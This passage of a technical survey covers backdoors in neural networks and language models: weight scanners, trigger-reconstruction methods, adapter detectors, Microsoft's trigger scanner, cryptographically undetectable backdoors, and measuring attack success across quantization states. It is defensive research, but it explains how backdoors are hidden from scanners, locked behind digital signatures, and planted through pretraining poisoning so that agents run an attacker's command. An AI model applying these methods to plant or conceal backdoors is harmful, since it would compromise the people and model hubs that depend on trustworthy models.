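CLP needs only the weights. It calculates how strongly each channel (a group of weights that detects one pattern) can amplify a change in its input, and deletes the channels that are far above average for their layer. For the Trojan neuron, this limit is the norm of its four input weights:

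√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

These methods repair a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. A cautious user could apply one to every downloaded model, but each model would lose some accuracy, even if it had no backdoor.

### Learning from other models

A meta-classifier classifies models as backdoored or clean. Its developer trains many models, plants backdoors in some, and teaches the classifier to distinguish the two groups using either their weights or their answers to a set of test inputs. MNTD and the five-feature detector for Lazarus edits both work this way. The developer needs a large collection of labelled models, and the classifier may not recognise backdoors unlike those in the collection.

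Some weight scanners calculate only a few summary numbers, such as the norm of each weight matrix or its spectrum (the singular values, σ, which measure the strength of its components). A defender can calculate these in seconds but needs clean models of the same design to know which values are normal.

| Method | Sign of a backdoor | What the defender needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | a very small change leads to one class | clean inputs and a short list of outputs |
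| ABS | one neuron forces a label | a few clean inputs |
| Fine-Pruning, ANP, RNP | neurons that are idle or unusually sensitive | clean inputs |
| CLP | channels that amplify far more than others | nothing |
| Meta-classifier | resemblance to known backdoored models | many labelled models |
| Norms and spectra | unusual size or shape of the weights | clean models or a reference model |

### Hidden triggers and conspicuous neurons

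Xu and colleagues compared 12 attacks and 17 defences, but they didn't test every pair. They tested all 12 attacks against nine defences that try to repair a model, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. They tested the five detectors that output a verdict, including Neural Cleanse, only against their own new attack. The results therefore measure how easily defenders can remove known backdoors, but not how often trigger reconstruction finds them.

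The main tests used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most defences received 1 percent of the training pictures, or 500, and CLP received none. Before any defence, every attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90 percent. The table shows the ASR afterwards for eight of the 12 attacks. FT-SAM, one of the five fine-tuning defences, corrects neurons with unusually large weights:

| Attack | How it works | Average ASR after pruning (%) | Average ASR after fine-tuning (%) | ASR after FT-SAM (%) |
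|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | visible patch | 33.9 | 29.8 | 2.8 |
| Blend | second picture mixed into the first | 39.7 | 62.0 | 1.7 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| IAD | different trigger for every picture | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| SSDT | activations made to look ordinary | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Adap-Blend | activations made to look ordinary | 66.1 | 33.3 | 22.4 |
| Narcissus | trigger built from features of the target class | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
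| DFBA | direct edits to a few weights | 5.0 | 54.6 | 5.2 |

The attacks with the least visible triggers were among the easiest to remove. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because the network has to amplify a faint trigger more. If the Trojan neuron's four pixels differed by only 0.1 instead of 1, its input weights would have to be ±10 instead of ±1 to produce the same activation. That would raise the norm of the weights from 2 to 20, and CLP and FT-SAM both target large norms.

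Narcissus fits this explanation too. Its trigger already resembles the target class, so the network needs to change less. The patches that attackers fit to a base model before merging have the same advantage.

To check that conspicuous neurons carry the backdoor, the team switched off the neurons whose outputs the trigger changed most. For each of the ten attacks in this test, doing so at some cut-off removed the backdoor and left accuracy high, which is better evidence than a correlation.

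Repairs vary greatly in how well they remove backdoors. Fine-Pruning left seven of the 12 backdoors with an ASR above 70 percent, so dormancy on clean inputs is a poor guide to which neurons to delete. The edited DFBA backdoor's ASR fell to about 10 percent after plain fine-tuning but stayed at 100 percent after two fine-tuning methods that were more elaborate. Even FT-SAM, the best defence on CIFAR-10, did worse with a different network on photographs from 200 classes, where three of eight attacks kept an ASR of 76 percent or more. An attacker who expects the weights to be inspected can also make a backdoor much harder to spot in them.

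### The TrojAI tests

The largest comparison of weight analysis with trigger reconstruction comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to find ways of checking a finished model when the buyer has no access to the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

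The programme ran as a series of competitive rounds. The evaluators built sets of clean and backdoored models and published some as reference sets. They tested the submitted detectors on withheld models so teams could not tune a detector to the answers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, models for several language tasks, game-playing and control agents trained by reinforcement learning, models for cybersecurity, and eventually large language models.

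Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger reconstruction took far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

Averaging over a layer's neurons can hide a backdoor when the layer is large. Say an attacker raises the norm of ten neurons by 1 each. The layer's average norm rises by 0.1 if it has 100 neurons, but by only 0.001 if it has 10,000. If clean models differ from one another by about 0.01, the first change is easy to detect, but the second is lost in the normal variation. A scanner that examines neurons one by one avoids this dilution, but each neuron it examines is another chance for a false alarm.

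Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. The general idea behind a method for images carried over to text, but the method didn't work without substantial changes because the inputs and model structures are so different.

Trigger reconstruction has another difficulty, which TrojAI calls natural Trojans. An honestly trained model may learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. A scanner that finds that a grassy background leads to the label "cow" has found a real weakness that an attacker could exploit, but nobody planted it. A reconstructed trigger shows that an input can control the model, but the defender needs other evidence to decide whether someone tampered with the model.

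### Two scanners for LoRA adapters

Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, so a scanner that reads only the weights would be useful there. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea, and their results seem to conflict.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, started from the idea that a simple rule, such as "give this fixed answer when the trigger appears", should need only one strong component in the adapter's weight changes. They measured the largest strength, the overall norm, and two signs of concentration:

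share of the largest = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

entropy = −Σ πᵢ × log πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

| Component strengths | Share of the largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, rises when a few weight changes are much larger than the rest. The team calculated all five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that lets each token use information from other tokens. They then fed the resulting 20 numbers into a simple classifier.

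For each of three base models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 3 billion parameters), the team fitted the classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It made no mistakes. This is a strong result, but the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as those in the fitting set. With only 50 clean test adapters per model, the false-positive rate could also still be about 6 percent, which is high for a hub where backdoors are rare.

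Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that teach a model to label users' prompts as attacks or harmless. The backdoor made the adapter label an attack as harmless when the trigger came before it. Each adapter changed 196 matrices, and for each of them Lelle calculated

size = norm of the weight change / √(rows × columns)

The detector used a single number, the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. The table gives it in millionths:

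| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean range | Poisoned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | 0.65 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by 4.6 on average, while clean adapters varied by about 1.1. On the larger model, poisoning raised it by only 0.53, while clean adapters varied by 2.1, mostly because each training run started from different random values. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B model.

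On a small Llama model, the original statistic fell almost to chance (0.56), while several others separated the adapters perfectly. But that test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, so one or two of the 19 statistics might do so by luck. The thresholds depended on the adapter's rank, the number of components it can have. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Since the rank is in an adapter's configuration file, a defender could at least choose the threshold for that rank.

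### Why the results differ

Although their headlines suggest more disagreement, both studies indicate that a weight scanner needs recalibration for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each base model and never tested whether a classifier for one model worked on another. Their analysis suggests it wouldn't, because adapters for the same base model resembled one another more than poisoned adapters for different base models did. The most informative statistic also varied, from kurtosis on Llama to entropy on Gemma.

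Recalibration was enough for the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models but not for Lelle's 7B model, possibly because the detectors had different amounts of information to learn from. A classifier with 20 inputs and 500 labelled adapters can learn to ignore variation unrelated to backdoors. Lelle examined one statistic at a time and had only 23 adapters for the 7B model.

The backdoor's location probably also matters. In the first study, the adapters apparently changed only the attention matrices of a single layer, so the backdoor had to fit into the few matrices that the scanner examined. Lelle's adapters also changed the gated neurons in every layer, and their backdoors worked through those neurons. Lelle showed this by replacing parts of a poisoned adapter's calculation with the corresponding values from a clean one. Doing this for the down weights in four middle-to-late layers reduced the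 ASR from 73 to 3 percent, while doing it for one kind of attention output never reduced it below 47 percent. A scanner limited to attention could miss much of such a backdoor.

The two backdoors also did different things. One made the model write an unusual fixed word, and in the Llama adapters with the most poisoned data, the strongest component of the weight change often pointed towards tokens from that word. The other only made the model choose between two labels it already used for its ordinary task. This may require a smaller and less concentrated change, but the evidence is mixed. On the 1.5B model, several of Lelle's measures of concentration had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64, while entropy reached 0.92 for the matrices of the gated neurons. Neither team has run its detector on the other's adapters, which would help test this.

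### Probing adapters with text

Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which does run the adapter. It puts about 40 different phrases in front of prompts that contain attacks, and measures how often each phrase makes the adapter call them harmless. It then calculates two numbers:

average rate = mean over all phrases

gap = rate for the most effective phrase − average rate

A narrow backdoor responds to one or two phrases and produces a large gap, while a broad one also raises the average. Thresholds for the gap, set on the 1.5B model, correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the 7B model and all four on Llama. They probably transfer partly because a change in 10 percent of answers means the same on every model, whereas the normal size of a weight change depends on the model's width, the rank and the starting values.

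The evidence for this is thin, however. Only two of those 11 adapters were clean, one for each base model. The clean 7B adapter had a gap of 0.016, which is about one changed answer in 60 for its worst phrase. The threshold is 0.025, so a second changed answer would have caused a false alarm.

The method also depends on suitable phrases. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83 to 87 percent of poisoned adapters on the 1.5B model, with no false alarms. With a different trigger made of common words, the gap failed completely. It worked elsewhere because the adapters had learned something broader than the full trigger. Two of the three poisoned Llama adapters responded to nearly any phrase that began with the trigger's first token. The defender also has to know what a successful attack looks like, which is easy for an adapter with two possible labels and much harder for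 a general chatbot.

### Searching for triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse compares a handful of classes and can adjust a pixel gradually. The same search is enormous for a language model, which has tens of thousands of tokens and can produce any sequence of them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers.

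It was easy to see that something was wrong with many of these models. Their accuracy on a truthfulness test differed from that of versions fine-tuned on clean data by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Finding the trigger was much harder. A scan of about 12,000 tokens often showed that the planted trigger worked well, but many other tokens worked too, and in one model the planted trigger ranked in the middle. A standard prompt optimisation method found inputs that stopped the model refusing, but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply a token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal found the planted trigger 42 percent of the time.

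*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a study of two backdoored chat models, also found that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful behaviour. Any working trigger is a warning to anyone deciding whether to use a model, but it is less helpful for deciding whether someone planted a backdoor, because clumsy fine-tuning can also leave a model easy to manipulate.

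Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't find a well-made backdoor. A normal model contains many harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and a search without a target would report these rules too. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to cover the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoor.

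### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft researchers that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. It narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. This works because language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

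The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, once for each of 510 settings for choosing tokens. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, this produced 6,120 texts. The test covered four ways of fine-tuning, including LoRA and two forms that use quantization. The texts that resembled poisoned examples matched them more closely than the other texts matched clean examples, and many contained the whole trigger.

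Next, the scanner groups the texts by the short strings they share, joins overlapping strings, and keeps those from the largest group. It cuts these into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and scores three effects:

- **Attention.** Tokens in a real trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The scanner averages the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate, and a low value is suspicious.
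- **Entropy.** A trigger makes the output more predictable. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, it is only 0.24 bits.
- **Difference in output.** The answer with a real trigger differs greatly from the answer to the same prompt without it.

The scanner combines the scores and returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs no gradients or further training, so it uses little compute for a method that runs the model. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens, and incomplete triggers were less effective on Phi-4-mini.

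Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no number, so a hub couldn't use the announcement to estimate how many warnings would be false. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models on a harder task, in which the trigger makes the model write insecure code. Insecure code can take many forms, so the output is less predictable than a fixed sentence and the entropy signal is weaker.

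Triggers based on meaning are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. A method that looks for recurring strings gets little evidence from relevant text that appears only once, although this experiment didn't test Microsoft's complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activations when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

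Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and is untested on models that also process images. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The method also relies on the attacker having planted the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no such examples for the model to memorise, so the first step could find nothing even if the trigger works every time.

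## Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

For some kinds of network, cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no scanner will ever catch, including scanners nobody has invented yet. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives a tester a model from either an honest training procedure or a procedure that also plants a backdoor. The tester knows how both procedures work, but not the attacker's secret key, and has to decide which one produced the model. The tester's advantage is:

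advantage = | Pr[alarm if backdoored] − Pr[alarm if honest] |

A perfect tester has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. The five-feature detector for Lazarus edits had an advantage of about 0.82 on its test checkpoints.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, roughly the length of the attacker's key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power of 1/n. At n = 100, a tester with an advantage of 1/n³, or one in a million, could become reliable by examining about a trillion models. A tester with the negligible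 advantage 2⁻ⁿ, about 10⁻³⁰, would need about 10⁶⁰ models.

A query-only tester can send inputs to the model and see its answers, while a full-weights tester can also see every parameter and the training data. Hiding a backdoor from a full-weights tester is strictly harder because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, that tester can run every check available to a query-only tester.

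### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

The simplest version works like a password. The model approves any application whose minor details match a secret pattern of 100 bits. A tester who sends a billion applications without knowing the pattern has less than one chance in 10²¹ of matching it. But anyone who reads the weights can find the pattern and use it.

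Digital signatures solve this problem. The backdoored model contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. A tester without the private key can't produce a valid signature in any reasonable time, so every query the tester tries gets the original model's answer.

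This query-only result applies to any kind of model whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a minimal cryptographic assumption.

Someone who can read the weights still can't feasibly reconstruct a trigger, because the public key doesn't help them create signatures. Collecting triggered applications doesn't help either, since a signature for one application isn't valid for another. However, Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that reading the network may reveal that it has a backdoor. A tester with full access to the weights might therefore recognise the signature check but be unable to activate the backdoor.

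They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights on any training data. The backdoor would survive any amount of such fine-tuning. But the rest of the network wouldn't change either, so a user who tried to teach it a new task would notice.

### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The second result holds against full-weights testers, but only for a special kind of network. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes:

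score = Σ wᵢ × cos( 2π × (gᵢ · x + bᵢ) )

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers for neuron i, and training sets only the outgoing weights wᵢ. The answer is yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Researchers call the cosines random Fourier features.

The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. This regularity means that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose two neurons output 0.8 and −0.3 and have outgoing weights of 2 and 1. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. Adding the secret vector changes the outputs to −0.8 and 0.3 and the score to −1.3, which flips the answer.

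To detect the regularity, a tester has to distinguish ordinary random vectors from vectors with a faint periodic pattern along an unknown direction. This problem, Continuous Learning With Errors, is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems being hard, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would threaten that encryption.

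Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one random hidden layer and the more common ReLU function, which turns negative totals into zero. The proof relies on a different assumption, the hardness of sparse PCA, which the attack in the next subsection also relies on.

Most networks have hidden layers that learn from data, and neither version covers these networks. Whether such a backdoor would survive further training is an open question. The cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the secret vector, which works on every other input.

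Kalavasis and colleagues later extended full-weights undetectability to a wider class of networks, including language models. As *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains, they convert a network into a circuit of logic gates, hide the backdoor there with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and convert the circuit back. The technique still requires far too much computation for practical use. In its survey of earlier work, the paper also describes backdoors in transformer language models that no efficient search can set off, even with access to the weights, but these are not fully undetectable.

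### Sparse Backdoor and the role of noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to make backdoors provably undetectable in the image classifiers people use. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a pre-trained network, leaving the earlier convolutional or transformer layers unchanged.

Their first difficulty is the definition. The proof for random features compares the attacker's numbers with a known random distribution, but a published network is one fixed set of weights, with no known distribution of honest alternatives. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding random noise to the weights:

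honest reference = original weights + noise

backdoored model = original weights + noise + hidden pattern

The clean and backdoored models differ only in the hidden pattern, and detecting it is the sparse PCA problem. Suppose you have ten lists of 512 random numbers. The problem is to tell whether the numbers are all independent or whether each list also contains some multiple of a single pattern that occupies 22 of the 512 positions. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose the positions. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but experts believe that none of them works if the pattern is weak enough compared with the noise. The proof that the backdoor is hard to detect depends on this noise, because the noise hides the pattern.

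The proof therefore assumes that harmless models are noisy copies of the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. Any detector that flags backdoored models must then flag harmless noisy ones at nearly the same rate. But honest publishers don't normally add such noise. A hub that compares an upload with the original weights and rejects unexplained changes would turn away both kinds of model, with little harm to anyone. The proof lets the tester know the original weights, so it rules out telling harmless noise from noise with a backdoor.

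The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. The advantage must approach zero as the layers grow, but can do so slowly. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂(d) would qualify, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. That is 0.11 for 512 inputs and still 0.05 for a million.

### What the Sparse Backdoor experiments show

The team tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), with ten random starts for each combination of network and data. The table compares models that received only noise with models that also received the backdoor:

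| Data | Network | Accuracy, noise only (%) | Accuracy, backdoored (%) | ASR, noise only (%) | ASR, backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.8 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 90.9 | 85.2 | 29.0 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
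| House numbers | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| German road signs | ConvNet | 88.6 | 80.8 | 12.4 | 75.0 |
| German road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| German road signs | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

The attack works, but the accuracy results count against the claim that it is undetectable. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and the defender in this game has access to clean data. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, noise alone left accuracy unchanged, while the backdoor lowered it by 9.1 points. A tester who knew the usual accuracy could identify most of these backdoored models without examining their weights. The transformer lost at most 1.4 points.

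Three existing scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn, had an average advantage of only 0.12. This result is much weaker than showing that every efficient tester would do badly.

The hidden pattern was also far stronger than the theorem's limit suggests. The theorem requires

variance of pattern / variance of noise ≪ k × √( log d / m )

where k is the number of positions in the pattern and m the number of outputs whose weights the attacker changes. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, the right side is 22 × √(6.24/10), or about 17. In the experiments, the left side was at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns how the ratio grows with the size of the network, and that it showed no systematic growth across their three networks. That is compatible with the theorem, but it doesn't establish that detection is hard at the sizes they tested.

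A rough calculation suggests that someone with the original weights could detect the backdoor by measuring how much the weights have changed. In units of the noise variance, noise adds about 512 to the squared length of the change in each output's weights, and the pattern adds another 9,200 on average. The changes in a backdoored model would therefore be more than four times as long as those from noise alone.

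The proof also has a gap, because it treats the strength of the pattern in each output's weights as an independent random draw, but the attack always gives the target class the largest draw. In ResNet-18 and the transformer, this affects the only layer that the attack changes. Choudhary and colleagues respond that the tester still doesn't know the hidden pattern, which is plausible, but their proof doesn't cover this case.

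### Why scanners still find backdoors

The 2022 theorems establish that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain networks. They don't guarantee that a backdoor planted by a method they don't cover will be undetectable, so a scanner that finds a BadNets patch or a Lazarus edit doesn't contradict them. Evading every current scanner also doesn't prove that a backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

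*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes an obstacle to proving that the most common kind of backdoor is hard to detect. In these attacks, the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, so ordinary training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

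Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules with secret keys. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, but both performed at chance when learning it was as hard as solving a known cryptographic problem.

The backdoors in the theorems avoid this obstacle because the attacker tampers with the random numbers or writes the mechanism directly into the network. Kaneko's result also has limited practical use for someone who has downloaded a model and has no triggered examples to learn from. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

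### Certifying the random numbers

A client who can't detect a backdoor in the finished model may not find it by checking the training either. In the attack on random features, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so a cryptographic proof of correct training would pass. Repeating segments of training from a saved checkpoint wouldn't reveal the backdoor if that checkpoint already contained the doctored numbers.

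The client therefore also has to certify the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Proving correct training takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof is much less useful when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there is no agreed algorithm to check the training against.

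### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes removing backdoors without first detecting them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Fine-tuning is a crude way to do this. In the Sparse Backdoor experiments, fine-tuning for 20 passes over a small clean dataset cut the attack success rate on ResNet-18 trained on house numbers from 80.4 to 3.1 percent, but the rate stayed above 99 percent for the ConvNet and the transformer on CIFAR-10.

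Randomized smoothing averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the alterations, but an attacker who knows the defender's settings can use a larger trigger. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too.

The 2024 method asks the model about random inputs far from the suspicious one. It builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Imagine a calculator that adds and subtracts, keeps the last four digits, and is wrong on a random 15 percent of questions, including 3,712 + 4,505. Pick a random number, say 2,000, and ask three other questions:

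3,712 + 2,000 = 5,712

4,505 − 2,000 = 2,505

5,712 + 2,505 = 8,217

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or 61 percent. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be wrong only about 1 percent of the time. The user never finds out which questions the calculator gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer for x is 2x + 1, and an attacker has rigged the model to answer 0 at x = 10. The defender queries the model at two random points, such as 30 and 50, gets 61 and 101, and extends the line through them back to 10, which gives 21. Repeating this and taking the median protects against cases where a random point is also rigged. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, and the defender needs no labelled examples.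 However, extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, a model with 1,000 input variables has to be 20,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the defender needs the corrected answer to be.

For another family of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can replace the whole model. The defender queries it to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then uses trusted examples to estimate how much each one matters. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to essentially the same replacement, whatever choices the attacker made.

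Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees hold even if the supplier is dishonest, and a defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples. But the guarantees require that the correct answers have a simple mathematical form and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary text meet these conditions, so the guarantees don't yet extend to the image classifiers and language models that people download.

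## How to measure vulnerability in a given model state

Nobody can prove that an ordinary downloaded model is free of backdoors, so anyone assessing its vulnerability has to measure it. Vulnerability can mean presence, which is whether the model contains a backdoor now, or susceptibility, which is how easily someone could plant one in its present state. The two can differ. An honestly trained model may pick up a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents, while a model that already has one may never be trained again, so its susceptibility to poisoned data hardly matters.

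A tester measures presence by looking for the backdoor's behaviour or its traces in the model as it is, and susceptibility by poisoning a copy and recording how much poisoned data it takes to implant a backdoor. A hub that distributes finished checkpoints mostly needs the test for presence, while a company about to fine-tune on other people's data needs both.

### Excess attack success rate

Suppose the tester knows the trigger, perhaps because someone has reported it. Since a clean model can also have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, the tester should subtract a clean model's rate:

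excess ASR in state s = ASR of the suspect in state s − ASR of a clean control in state s

If the tester quantizes or fine-tunes the suspect model, they have to do the same to the control. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* makes this kind of comparison, testing both models on the same triggered inputs under identical conditions.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester runs a suspect checkpoint and a clean control on 1,000 triggered inputs in each of four states:

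| State | Suspect's ASR (%) | Control's ASR (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 ± 0.8 |
| 8 bits | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 ± 1.0 |
| 4 bits | 88.0 | 6.0 | 82.0 ± 2.5 |
| 16 bits, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 10.8 | 1.2 ± 2.8 |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals that treat the two models' answers as independent. The checkpoint looks clean at 16 bits, the form in which the publisher released it, but has an obvious backdoor at 4 bits. Fine-tuning multiplied the checkpoint's ASR by 12, which would look suspicious without a control, but it did nearly the same to the clean model.

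An assessment should report the highest excess among the states in which people are likely to use the model, rather than the average. The average excess over the four states is 21 points, but a user who runs the 4-bit version faces 82 points and most other users face almost none. The average also depends on how many harmless states the tester includes. Adding 16 states with no excess would lower it to 4.2 points without making the 4-bit version any safer.

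The maximum tends to be too high because it favors measurements inflated by chance. If both models have a true ASR of 1 percent in each of 20 states, the largest of the 20 measured differences will typically be about 0.8 percentage points by chance. The tester should repeat the worst result on fresh inputs before raising an alarm.

The state also includes the machine that runs the model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) examines whether its backdoors survive when the user changes the number format or the batch size (how many inputs the computer processes together), so those settings are worth recording along with the weights.

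### A backdoor that appeared after clean training

The pattern in the invented table also occurs in real models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor made the agents issue the attacker's command.

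The ASR was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the test presented the trigger. Clean instruction training taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model's ASR was 92.0 percent after instruction training, 91.3 percent after preference training, and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the pretrained checkpoint could have judged it nearly harmless.

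Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger, so the excess ASR equals the ASR. Accuracy on general benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3 percent.

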